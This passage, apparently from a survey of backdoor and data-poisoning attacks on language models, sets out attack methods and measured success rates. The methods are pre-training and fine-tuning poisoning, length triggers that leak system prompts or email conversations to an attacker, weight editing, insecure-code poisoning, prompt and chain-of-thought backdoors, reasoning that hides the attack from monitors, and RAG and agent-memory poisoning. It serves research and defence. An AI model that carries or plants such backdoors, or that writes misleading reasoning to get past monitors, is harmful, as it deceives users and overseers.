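| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching from English to German | The ASR passes 80% at 50 to 90 examples, for training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 |

For the Llama experiments they fitted a formula, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

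$$\mathrm{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit similar data, so this one is better used to summarize their results than to extrapolate from them.

The loss calculation above partly explains the pattern, because clean examples without the trigger don't change the best response to the trigger. They could still slow the learning or make the model forget what it learned. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They suspect that the number of successive training steps with poisoned data matters too. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same steps, the model needed more poisoned examples overall.

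The required number of poisoned examples also depends on settings the attacker doesn't control. In one GPT-3.5 experiment, it fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate was 16 times higher (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as the dataset grows, provided the other settings stay the same.

### What the gibberish result shows

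Gibberish is an easy behaviour to train into a model, since any random text after the trigger will do. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pre-training, without further training. Compliance with harmful requests would have been a poor test at that stage, because a model that has only been pre-trained will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

An attacker with a subtler goal, such as false claims about one company, has to teach the model when to act and what to write. The study leaves open whether 250 documents are enough to teach behaviour this complex. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a backdoor that steals data, and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The German experiments come somewhat closer to a subtle goal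 because the output has to be fluent and fit the text, but switching language is still a single change that applies to any input.

The backdoors also have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues simulated this step for the German backdoor by training models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 and almost to zero for the Pythia model. They write that they have not shown an attack that persists through realistic training of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors that survived safety training, but they had not planted them during pre-training.

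The result undermines the idea that larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the largest model's data would need about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contain.

### When the task is the trigger

Sun and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples fixed in most of their experiments and varied the attacker's goal. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all came from one writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The attacker's goal was to make the model mention a certain year, animal, place or person whenever it did that task.

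They call the attack trigger-free because the prompts contain no special string, but the task itself works as a trigger, much as the topic does in virtual prompt injection. The chosen word appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average and 6.6% in the worst case. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by one percentage point on average.

On the poetry task, the mean attack success rate across all models and goals was 38.8%. With the goal that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models, and the highest was 91.5%. All of these attacks used ten examples, so an evaluation that tries only one goal can badly underestimate a model's vulnerability.

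Some attack goals required the same word every time, while others accepted any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. With five mentions in each poisoned example, the category goal for years had an attack success rate of 77.9%, compared with 64.5% for a single fixed year. For people's names, the fixed goal had the higher rate, at 50.4% compared with 12.7% for the category.

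The ten poisoned examples for years contained seven different years, but the models wrote an average of 39, and 82% of the years they wrote had never appeared in the poisoned data, which suggests they had learned a rule about years. For names, the models produced between four and nine, mostly repeating the two or three they had seen most. The loss calculation allows both outcomes, and which one occurs seems to depend on the kind of category.

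The attack worked better when each poisoned example repeated the fixed word. The ASR was 57.7% when the word appeared five times and 26.0% when it appeared once. Longer answers were harder to poison. For a word that appeared once, the ASR fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers, probably because the word made up a smaller part of what the model had to learn. The attack was weaker on two storytelling tasks, with mean ASRs of 22.0% and 12.3%. Their prompts averaged 35 and 56 words, compared with three for the poetry prompts, so they left the model less freedom.

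Some of these figures may overstate the attack's effect, because the attack success rate (ASR) counts any mention of the chosen word, and a model that hasn't been poisoned may also mention birds in an ordinary poem.

The effect of the training method is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, but 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute the difference to dilution of the poisoned signal. But their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate makes poisoning easier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training all the weights is itself safer.

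Sun and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect once they controlled for the other factors. In the brand-mention results for OPT, however, larger models were more susceptible.

### Input length as a trigger

The triggers described so far all depend on the content of the input, but *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses its length. Transformers, the standard design for language models, process many tokens in parallel, so they need a separate signal for token order, called positional encoding. This signal also carries information about the input's length. An attacker can therefore poison a dataset without adding a suspicious word, by pairing natural texts above a certain length with the output they want.

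Wen and colleagues first tested the attack on classification, with four models of about 4 to 7 billion weights. Triggers that required an exact length, a range of lengths or a minimum length all had attack success rates (ASRs) above 96% on news articles. An unaltered model gave the target label 25% of the time, because there were four possible topics. Gemma 3's clean accuracy fell only from 91.68% to 91.01%. With just 90 poisoned examples, the average ASR was 91.43%.

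The models were using the distances between tokens, which normally grow with the text, rather than some other feature of long texts, such as their style. The researchers tested this by leaving short inputs unchanged but altering the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Tripling the spacing between positions activated the backdoor in every case, though the inputs were still well below the trigger length.

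In a second set of experiments, on generated text, the attacker wanted the model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) once the input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed it in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The rate rose gradually because neighbouring positions have similar encodings. The test prompts had not appeared in training, so the model must have learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given.

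Because conversations grow, a length trigger can also activate without anyone intending it to. In one test, the backdoored model was meant to write a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker. It did so with the right content in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700. The 75% figure comes from 32 trials, and the test compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and did not assume that a system would carry out every such call.

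Common trigger lengths can weaken the attack, since clean examples may also meet the condition. Adding 100 clean examples at the trigger length reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for an exact length to 78.12%. The ASR for a minimum length was still 94.90%, perhaps because the poisoned examples covered a wider range of lengths. Later fine-tuning on news classification also weakened the attack, reducing the ASR for revealing the system prompt to about 40%.

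### Editing weights instead of data

An attacker who can change the weights directly doesn't need a poisoned corpus. Researchers developed model editing to correct individual facts in a trained model, and the same method can plant a backdoor. It treats part of the network as a lookup table, in which a matrix of weights $W$ turns an internal representation of the input, $k$, into a value that influences the output. The attacker looks for a small change $\Delta$ such that

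$$(W+\Delta)k_t\approx v_t \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta k\approx 0 \text{ for ordinary inputs}$$

where $k_t$ represents the trigger and $v_t$ leads to the attacker's output. The two conditions correspond to the two halves of the backdoor definition.

Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *BadEdit*, which needed only 15 samples. They reported attack success rates of up to 100% and found that the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues (2024) extended editing to free text in *MEGen*, whose backdoored models complete the requested task and add the attacker's content to the answer.

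The figure of 15 samples isn't comparable with 250 documents, because editing is model poisoning and the attacker must have access to the weights.

### Why code is a different target

Developers rarely keep a suggestion that doesn't compile, and the code a poisoned model suggests must also fit the surrounding program and look plausible to a reader. Dataset builders may apply similar checks to the poisoned training files, removing broken code and scanning for known flaws.

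These requirements limit the attacker less than they might seem to. Most software tests check whether a program works, and insecure programs often do. For example, a program that uses an outdated encryption method still encrypts and decrypts files correctly. The attacker can choose flaws like this, which don't affect the program's normal function. As with summaries, a program can often be continued in several acceptable ways, so the attacker may only need to make the model more likely to produce a poor option that already exists in its training data.

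### From autocompletion to code generation

Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types, including one based on GPT-2. They tried to make the models suggest a weak encryption mode, an outdated protocol for secure connections, or too little computation in password-based encryption. Poisoning raised the models' confidence in the insecure option from 0–20% to 30–100%, depending on the goal and the model.

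They also aimed the attack at particular developers or projects. They used features typical of the target's files as the trigger, so the model was much more likely to make the insecure suggestion there than elsewhere. As with topic triggers, the victims activate the backdoor during their normal work.

In this attack, the insecure code appeared openly in the poisoned files. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani et al., 2023) and *CodeBreaker* (Yan et al., 2024) both disguise the flaw so that automated scanners are less likely to find it.

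Aghakhani and colleagues compared *TrojanPuzzle* with simpler attacks, using 160 poisoned files among 80,000. For a flaw that lets attackers run scripts on a web page, the rate of insecure suggestions after one pass through the training data was roughly 30% for openly poisoned code, 19% for poisoned code in documentation and 4% for *TrojanPuzzle*. After three passes, the rate for *TrojanPuzzle* rose to about 21%. The *TrojanPuzzle* examples never show the complete flaw, so the model has to infer part of it, which seems to take more training.

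*CodeBreaker* had a more demanding goal, since the code the model suggested also had to pass a vulnerability scanner. The success rates of the three attacks can't be compared directly, because Schuster and colleagues measured the model's confidence in one option, Aghakhani and colleagues counted insecure suggestions, and *CodeBreaker* counted only the insecure suggestions that a scanner missed.

Later work attacked models that write code from a description rather than complete a line. Cotroneo and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned the training data of several such models. The attack's success depended strongly on the model and the poisoning rate but not on the type of flaw. The generated code remained as correct as before, so tests of correctness alone would not have revealed the attack.

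It is less clear how many poisoned files an attacker would need to plant such a flaw when a large model is pre-trained. Souly and colleagues did not test code. An insecure suggestion has to fit the program around it, so it is less like gibberish than like the subtle goals that their study left open.

Poisoned code can also change how a model writes ordinary text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming. In another experiment, the code was insecure only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the harmful or hostile answers also appeared mainly with the trigger. An attacker who wanted only to put a flaw in some software could therefore create a much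 broader backdoor, and its effects on conversation might be easier to notice than the flaw.

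## How are a model's prompts and step-by-step reasoning attacked?

An attacker who controls part of a model's prompt can plant a backdoor without training the model. Companies usually add instructions, worked examples and formatting to the user's question, and the user never sees them. Whoever writes this hidden text can include an instruction that takes effect only under a certain condition. Other attackers train the model so that a trigger changes the reasoning steps it writes before an answer, or stops it from writing any.

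### Who controls the hidden prompt

*Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies customised assistants such as the "GPTs" that people build on ChatGPT. The builder describes the assistant's job in ordinary language, and OpenAI runs its own model with that description in the prompt. Other people can use the assistant or connect it to their software, but they can't read the description. OpenAI has reported more than 3 million of these assistants. Users may trust one because a well-known company made the model, even though a stranger wrote the instructions.

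According to *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an attacker could also reach a prompt through the prompt-writing services that some people buy from, or by intercepting the prompt on its way to the model. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds shared prompt templates and agent systems as possible routes.

These attacks all happen at inference, so they work even on commercial models available only over the internet. But a backdoor in one assistant's instructions affects only the people who use that assistant.

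### Instruction backdoors

In an instruction backdoor, the hidden prompt describes the normal task and adds a rule for inputs that meet a condition. Zhang and colleagues tested rules triggered by a particular word (word-level), a grammatical form such as a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause (syntax-level), or a topic (semantic-level). With a semantic-level rule, the assistant might label every message about world news as negative, whatever its tone.

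They tested these rules on six models and five classification datasets. The word-level attack had an ASR of 100% on text-message spam with every model. It was less reliable on product reviews, where the ASR for Mixtral, an open model, was 29.3% for one target label and 48.6% for another. These reviews are long, and Mixtral followed the rule more often when the trigger word came at the end.

A semantic backdoor also depends on how well the model recognises the topic. GPT-4 gave the attacker's label in about 96% of cases when the trigger was spam, but in only 58.5% or 69.0% when the trigger was legitimate messages, depending on which label the attacker chose. Half of the test messages already had the attacker's label, so 58.5% is only slightly better than no attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the models' difficulty recognising legitimate messages.

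They also tested tasks with longer outputs. The trigger word was meant to make the model answer a maths problem with a fixed number, or decline to translate or summarise a text.

| Model | Translation ASR | Summarisation ASR | Maths ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 99.5% | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 100% | 27.5% | 12.0% |
| Mixtral | 100% | 37.5% | 8.5% |
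| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |

The commercial models were the most vulnerable on summaries and maths, probably because they follow instructions better. The weakness is hard to train away because the attack relies on an ability that users want.

The backdoor rule is written in plain language, so a company that hosts assistants can search for it. Zhang and colleagues added a backdoor to 198 real assistant prompts and had GPT-3.5 check each sentence for rules that change the output under some condition. The model found every backdoor but also flagged 5.8% of the harmless prompts. At that rate, checking 3 million assistants would produce about 174,000 false alarms.

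### Poisoned examples

An attacker can also let the model infer the rule from examples in the prompt. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, call their version ICLAttack, after in-context learning (ICL). Suppose a prompt contains several correctly labelled film reviews, and the attacker inserts the same harmless sentence into some of the negative ones. Every label is still correct, as in a clean-label attack on training data, but the model may connect the sentence with the negative label and mislabel a positive review that contains it.

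In a second version, the attacker changes the wording around the label in some of the negative examples and uses the same wording around the user's review, without changing the review itself. The trigger is in the template, so the attack affects every review that the attacker formats this way.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.3 to 180 billion weights, on classification. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 95.0% on the OPT family. On film reviews, the largest model, Falcon, had an ASR of 86.6% with poisoned examples and 80.8% with poisoned wording. The ASR depended heavily on the trigger's position. For one OPT model, it was 99.8% with the trigger sentence at the end of the text, 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% at random positions.

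The attack is much less effective on some other models. When Ren and colleagues repeated it on film reviews, the ASR was 93.3% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, 47.6% for Llama 3 with 8 billion, 6.9% for GPT-3.5 and 7.2% for GPT-4o. On the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, poisoned examples gave ASRs of 40% to 53%, close to the 50% they used as the chance level, while an explicit instruction gave 90% to 100%. So "universal" in the title is too strong, at least for poisoned examples.

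Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why such examples work. They assume that the model weighs two explanations of the examples in its prompt: the real task and the attacker's rule. Let $R$ be the weight of the task explanation divided by the weight of the attack explanation. By Bayes' theorem, for $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples,

$$R\propto R_0\cdot r_p^{\,m}\cdot r_c^{\,n}$$

$R_0$ is the ratio before the model sees any examples. For each poisoned example, $r_p$ is the probability of its label under the real task divided by its probability under the attacker's rule, and $r_c$ is the same ratio for each clean example. The paper shows that the probability of a successful attack is at most $1/(1+R)$.

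If $R_0=100$, $r_p=0.2$, $r_c=1.5$ and the relation holds with equality, four poisoned examples alone give $R=0.16$, so the attack could succeed up to 86% of the time. Adding six clean examples raises $R$ to 1.8 and lowers this limit to 35%. In the experiments, adding well-chosen clean examples lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points on average.

The theory may also help to explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o resisted ICLAttack. The attack's poisoned examples have correct labels, so if a model gives the correct label a high probability, the examples are about as likely under the real task as under the attacker's rule. This puts $r_p$ close to 1, so the examples provide little evidence for the attacker's rule. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. OPT with 13 billion weights labelled 93.5% of ordinary reviews correctly and had an ASR of 93.2%, while GPT-3.5 labelled 95.4%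 correctly and had an ASR of 6.9%.

### Changing the model that reads the examples

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes the opposite setup, in which the attacker supplies the model and an honest user writes the prompt. The attacker chooses a task, such as sentiment classification, but doesn't know how the user will phrase it or which examples they will give. So the backdoor has to work with any reasonable prompt for that task, without affecting any other task.

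They fine-tuned models on clean and triggered examples of the task in a single prompt format, with the objective

$$L(\theta_p)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_p}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\lVert\theta_p-\theta_c\rVert_2$$

The first term is the usual training error. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, penalises the distance between the new and original weights, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

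The largest model, with 6 billion weights, had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% on all 12 prompt formats not seen in training. Prompts that gave higher accuracy on the normal task also tended to give a higher ASR. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is therefore likely to strengthen the backdoor without knowing it. The attack also reduced performance on other tasks, although most models kept at least 75% of it.

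Anyone with access to the weights could remove this backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text for 500 steps, compared with the 400,000 steps of the original pre-training. Users without that access could weaken it only if they knew the trigger. When Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into the examples in the prompt and kept the correct labels, the ASR fell, because the examples showed that the trigger had nothing to do with the label. The ASR fell less in larger models.

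### BadChain

Poisoned examples that change only the answer work badly on problems that take several steps. Xiang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on reasoning tasks, and its attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 18.3%. The poisoned examples contained odd answers but did not show the model how to get from a question to those answers.

BadChain supplies the missing step. A normal worked example in a chain-of-thought prompt has a question $q$, reasoning steps $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and an answer $a$. The attacker changes some of the examples as follows:

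$$[\,q,\;s_1,\dots,s_M,\;a\,]\;\longrightarrow\;[\,q\oplus t,\;s_1,\dots,s_M,\;s^*,\;a^*\,]$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $s^*$ is an extra step and $a^*$ is the answer that the extra step produces. The model learns from these examples to add the step when a question contains the trigger.

Suppose a question asks how many pens Mia has left after she buys four packs of six and gives three pens away. The model normally reasons that $4\times6=24$ and $24-3=21$, and answers 21. If the prompt's poisoned examples double the result, and the trigger appears in the question, the model completes the same two steps correctly, then takes an extra step, $21\times2=42$, and answers 42.

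Xiang and colleagues tested four models on six datasets. In the three maths datasets, the extra step multiplied the result by 2.1. It moved the answer to the next letter in multiple-choice questions and reversed the answer in true-or-false questions. In a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of words, it reversed the order of the letters. The table covers one trigger, made of meaningless characters, with standard chain-of-thought prompting. The last three rows are averages over the datasets.

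| Test | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 65.7% | 89.1% | 79.2% | 97.0% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 82.4% | 84.8% | 57.8% | 82.4% |
| ASDiv (maths word problems) | 83.7% | 95.7% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 66.4% | 99.9% | 78.3% | 99.6% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 92.6% | 100% | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Letter (joining last letters) | 40.0% | 63.4% | 89.9% | 92.6% |
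| Average ASR | 71.8% | 88.8% | 80.7% | 94.4% |
| Average rate of the attacker's exact answer | 35.4% | 54.3% | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Average accuracy without an attack | 56.5% | 62.1% | 73.3% | 86.7% |

The ASR here measures how often the model carries out the extra step. A stricter test is how often the model gives the attacker's exact answer, because it must also get everything before that step right. But this test can overstate the attack's success on true-or-false questions, where any wrong answer matches the attacker's. On these questions, the simpler attack without an extra step had an ASR of 0% on PaLM 2, yet the model still gave the attacker's answer 42.4% of the time.

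Across all settings, including those with a second trigger made of rare words, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 76.6% for Llama 2, 87.1% for PaLM 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5 and 97.0% for GPT-4. Some settings used self-consistency, in which the model answers a question ten times and the most common answer is chosen. This usually raises accuracy, but the ASR was as high or higher with it in 41 of 48 comparisons. If the model adds the false step in most attempts, the false answer becomes the most common one and is chosen.

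BadChain's success can depend on where the trigger appears. On school maths, GPT-4's ASR was 97% with the trigger at the end of the question, but 10% with it at the beginning and 6% with it in the middle. The attack can also reduce accuracy on questions without the trigger, which users might notice. With the rare-word trigger, Llama 2's accuracy on untriggered school maths problems fell from 49.6% to 30.5%.

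### Are stronger reasoners more susceptible?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Of the four models tested, GPT-4 has the highest accuracy and the highest attack success rate, and Llama 2 has the lowest of both. But PaLM 2 has a higher attack success rate than GPT-3.5 despite being less accurate, and four models are a small sample for inferring a trend.

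Other researchers have reported the same trend. In *ELBA-Bench*, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved 71.0% of school maths problems and had an ASR of 99.2%, while GPT-3.5 solved 57.3% and had an ASR of 79.4%. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeated BadChain on Llama models and also found that the better reasoners were more vulnerable. Li, Huang and colleagues describe weaker models as "too naive" for the attack to work well.

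Ren and colleagues' results suggest that much of this difference comes from the models' ordinary ability at the task. On school maths, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) added the false step 86.3% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer only 8.3% of the time. For Llama 3 (8 billion weights), the figures were 98.3% and 69.1%. Both models usually copied the step, but Llama 2 rarely calculated the right number to apply it to.

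A calculation with Xiang and colleagues' figures supports this. If copying the step and solving the problem are independent, the model should give the attacker's exact answer at a rate equal to the ASR times its normal accuracy. For GPT-4 on school maths, that gives $0.970\times0.912=88\%$, and the measured rate was 89.0%. For Llama 2, it gives 33%, compared with a measured 32.8%. A model that reasons better therefore gives the attacker more exact answers even if it adds the step no more often.

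The ASR itself also seems to rise with ability, but less steadily, and it varies between experiments. Ren and colleagues found ASRs of 22.8% and 29.2% for the two Llama models on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 66.4% for Llama 2 in the original paper. Differences in model size or in the examples may explain the gap.

These comparisons all use models from 2024 or earlier, which reason step by step because the prompt shows them how. Newer reasoning models learn in training to write long chains of thought, so users have less need to give them worked examples, and an attacker has fewer chances to poison any. These models also often check their own results, and might flag a multiplication that the problem doesn't call for. But they are better at picking up patterns from a prompt, which could make poisoned examples more effective. The trend among older models is weak evidence about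 which effect is stronger.

### Backdoors trained into the reasoning

Attackers who can fine-tune a reasoning model can also train it to answer without reasoning when a trigger appears, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *BoT* (short for Break CoT). They used 200 triggered questions with bare answers and 200 ordinary questions with full reasoning. In one version, the model learned to imitate these responses. In another, it was trained on pairs of responses to prefer the bare answer when the trigger was present and the reasoned one when it was absent.

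The experiments covered three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and two other open reasoning models, Marco-o1 and QwQ. With an everyday phrase as the trigger, the attack succeeded between 92.9% and 100% of the time, and the models still reasoned on at least 96.4% of questions without the trigger. Asking the models to answer without thinking was less effective than the backdoor. It never worked on DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, and worked 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1.

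These ASRs count responses whose reasoning section is empty, which doesn't guarantee that the model stopped reasoning. In the imitation version, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of only 18 tokens with the trigger, compared with 1,487 without it. But in the preference version, the middle-sized one still wrote 641 tokens with the trigger, so it may have moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

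A model that skips its chain of thought can still answer correctly. Marco-o1 was 17% more accurate on a set of maths problems than the model it was built from, but wrote about 2.7 times as much text. Losing that reasoning would matter most on hard problems. On easy ones, a user might even want the model to skip it, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the same switch could save time and computing costs.

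*Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on both the steps a model writes and its final answer. The attacker publishes an adapter, a small set of weights that users add to a trusted open model, and advertises it as an improvement. When the trigger appears, the model produces harmful output along with reasoning the attacker has chosen.

Training the reasoning and the answer at once tends to be unstable, because they form one long sequence and a change to the reasoning can disrupt the answer. Chang and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the first, the model learns to give the harmful answer after the trigger, even though the reasoning before it is innocent or reads like a refusal. In the second, the model learns reasoning that fits the harmful answer. They report that the method worked on several open models and that further training on safety-focused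 reasoning can serve as a defense.

### When the written reasoning exposes the attack

Anyone who reads a full BadChain response has a good chance of noticing the attack, since the last step has no basis in the question. But many people and programs never read the reasoning. A spreadsheet tool may take only the final number, and some commercial systems hide the chain of thought from users. An unexplained step is also harder to spot in an argument than in a calculation, because one more plausible sentence may not stand out when the model weighs evidence for a yes-or-no question.

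Break CoT can be detected by the missing reasoning. If a model normally writes 1,500 tokens and suddenly writes 18, an operator can easily detect the change by counting tokens, without reading the text. But a short response to a simple question looks normal, and a user who never sees the reasoning will not notice that it is missing.

The two stages of *Unreal Thinking* require different checks. After the first stage, the reasoning looks harmless but contradicts the answer, so a monitor would have to compare the two to detect the attack. Chain-of-Scrutiny is a defence that looks for this kind of mismatch. After the second stage, the reasoning and the answer agree, so comparing them is less useful, but a monitor could catch the attack by reading the reasoning, which now supports something harmful. If the attacker had a subtler goal, such as recommending one company's product, the reasoning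 could look harmless and still agree with the answer.

Reasoning that looks normal is also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite several studies in which the model's written steps were incomplete or seemed to have been produced to justify an answer it had reached in some other way. This can help an attacker who trains only the final answer, because the model may explain that answer plausibly without being trained to.

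## How does a planted document or memory entry change an answer or a plan?

The attacks in the previous section require control of the prompt or the model. An attacker who can only add text to a collection has to rely on the system to retrieve that text and put it in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems retrieve text from a collection of documents, and many agents retrieve it from a memory of their earlier tasks.

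### How the system finds a text

An encoder is a small model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every text in the store. When a question arrives, it computes an embedding for the question too and selects the $k$ texts whose embeddings are closest, which is a nearest-neighbour search. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

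$$s(Q,T)=\frac{f(Q)\cdot f(T)}{\lVert f(Q)\rVert\,\lVert f(T)\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $Q$ the question and $T$ a text in the store. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds) and the question's embedding were $(3,4)$. A text at $(4,3)$ would score $24/25=0.96$ and a text at $(5,0)$ would score 0.6, so the system would select the text at $(4,3)$ first. The score depends only on how close a text is to the question. It takes no account of whether the text is true or who wrote it.

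### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text has to do. The attacker picks a target question $Q$ and a target answer $R$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean store, $\Gamma$ the planted texts, and $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the $k$ texts that the system selects from both. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\;\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R$$

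The model receives only the selected texts, so a planted text $P$ can affect the answer only if it meets the retrieval condition, $P\in\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$. It must also meet the generation condition, which is that it leads the model to answer $R$. Zou and colleagues state this condition with $P$ as the only selected text, $\mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$, reasoning that a text that produces $R$ alone is more likely to produce it alongside other texts.

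The two conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would match it closely but contain no answer. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, texts aimed only at retrieval had an attack success rate of 3%, although the system almost always selected them. Texts aimed only at the answer reached 69%, although the system selected only about half of them. Texts aimed at both conditions reached 97%. On HotpotQA, another dataset, texts aimed only at the answer worked every time because they were already close enough to the questions.

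Suppose somebody asks when a town's museum opened, and the system selects the five highest-scoring passages. The best clean passages score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72. A planted passage with a false date scores 0.78, so it ranks fourth and replaces the passage at 0.72. It would have had no effect with a score of 0.70.

The model now reads four clean passages and one false one. In this situation, Zou and colleagues found that the model gave the attacker's answer to 48% of target questions from Natural Questions. If people word the museum question in 100 different ways and the system selects the planted passage for 80 of them, the attacker can expect about 38 false answers:

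$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{selected})\times\Pr(R\mid\text{selected})=0.80\times0.48\approx0.38$$

Planted text can mislead the model only if the search retrieves it, so the attack's overall success rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which retrieved text misleads the model. Halving either rate halves the overall rate, so a defender can work on whichever stage is easier to protect.

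More planted passages improve the attacker's chances at the second stage. The model gave the attacker's answer to 76% of the questions when two of the five passages were planted, 84% when three were, and 100% when all five were. If the system selected three planted passages for 80 of the 100 wordings and none for the rest, the attacker could expect about 67 false answers.

### What PoisonedRAG achieved

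Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets and planted five texts for each question. The attacker could not read the store or use the model. In the version shown below, the attacker could not access the retriever either.

| Dataset | Clean texts in the store | Correct answers without an attack | ASR with PaLM 2 | ASR across eight models | ASR with PaLM 2 after rewording the question |
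|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% | 79% |

A large store gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few clean texts closest to the question. The system selected a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed.

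These ASRs describe a favourable case for the attacker, who planted five texts, as many as the system selected. On HotpotQA, the model usually read only planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the selected texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. With one planted text among five, the ASR was still between 35% and 54%, depending on the dataset and version of the attack. These results don't necessarily contradict the claim, because a clean text may be about the right subject without containing the answer.

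Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's false answer. Checking the responses by hand lowered the measured attack success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions from 97% to 92%. In one miscounted response, the model gave the false answer as true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct one.

None of the four defences tested stopped the attack. Rewording each question before the search reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 6 to 12 percentage points (see table). Removing duplicate texts had no effect, since the planted texts all differed. A perplexity filter could not catch most planted texts without also flagging many clean ones. Selecting 50 texts instead of five worked better, because at most five of the 50 could be planted, but the ASR on HotpotQA was still 41%. It also requires more computation for every answer, because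 the model has to read more.

The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. An agent writes its own search queries, which may be less similar to the planted texts than the original question was.

### One question or any question

In PoisonedRAG, the target question acts as the trigger, so the attacker has to plant separate texts for each question. At five texts per question, an attack on 1,000 questions requires 5,000 texts.

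Other attacks use a trigger that can appear in a request on any subject, so the same few planted entries work for every request that contains it. But users would rarely type such a trigger by chance, so an attacker might need to insert it into their requests, for example through a shared prompt template.

### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as examples for the next action. This combines retrieval with the poisoned examples described in the previous section. The trigger has to make the system select the poisoned examples as well as influence the model, whereas in BadChain those examples are already in the prompt.

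Let $q$ be a user's request, $t$ the trigger, $\mathcal{D}_p$ the memory with the planted entries and $\mathcal{E}_K$ the $K$ entries the system selects. The attacker wants a trigger that makes both of these averages as high as possible:

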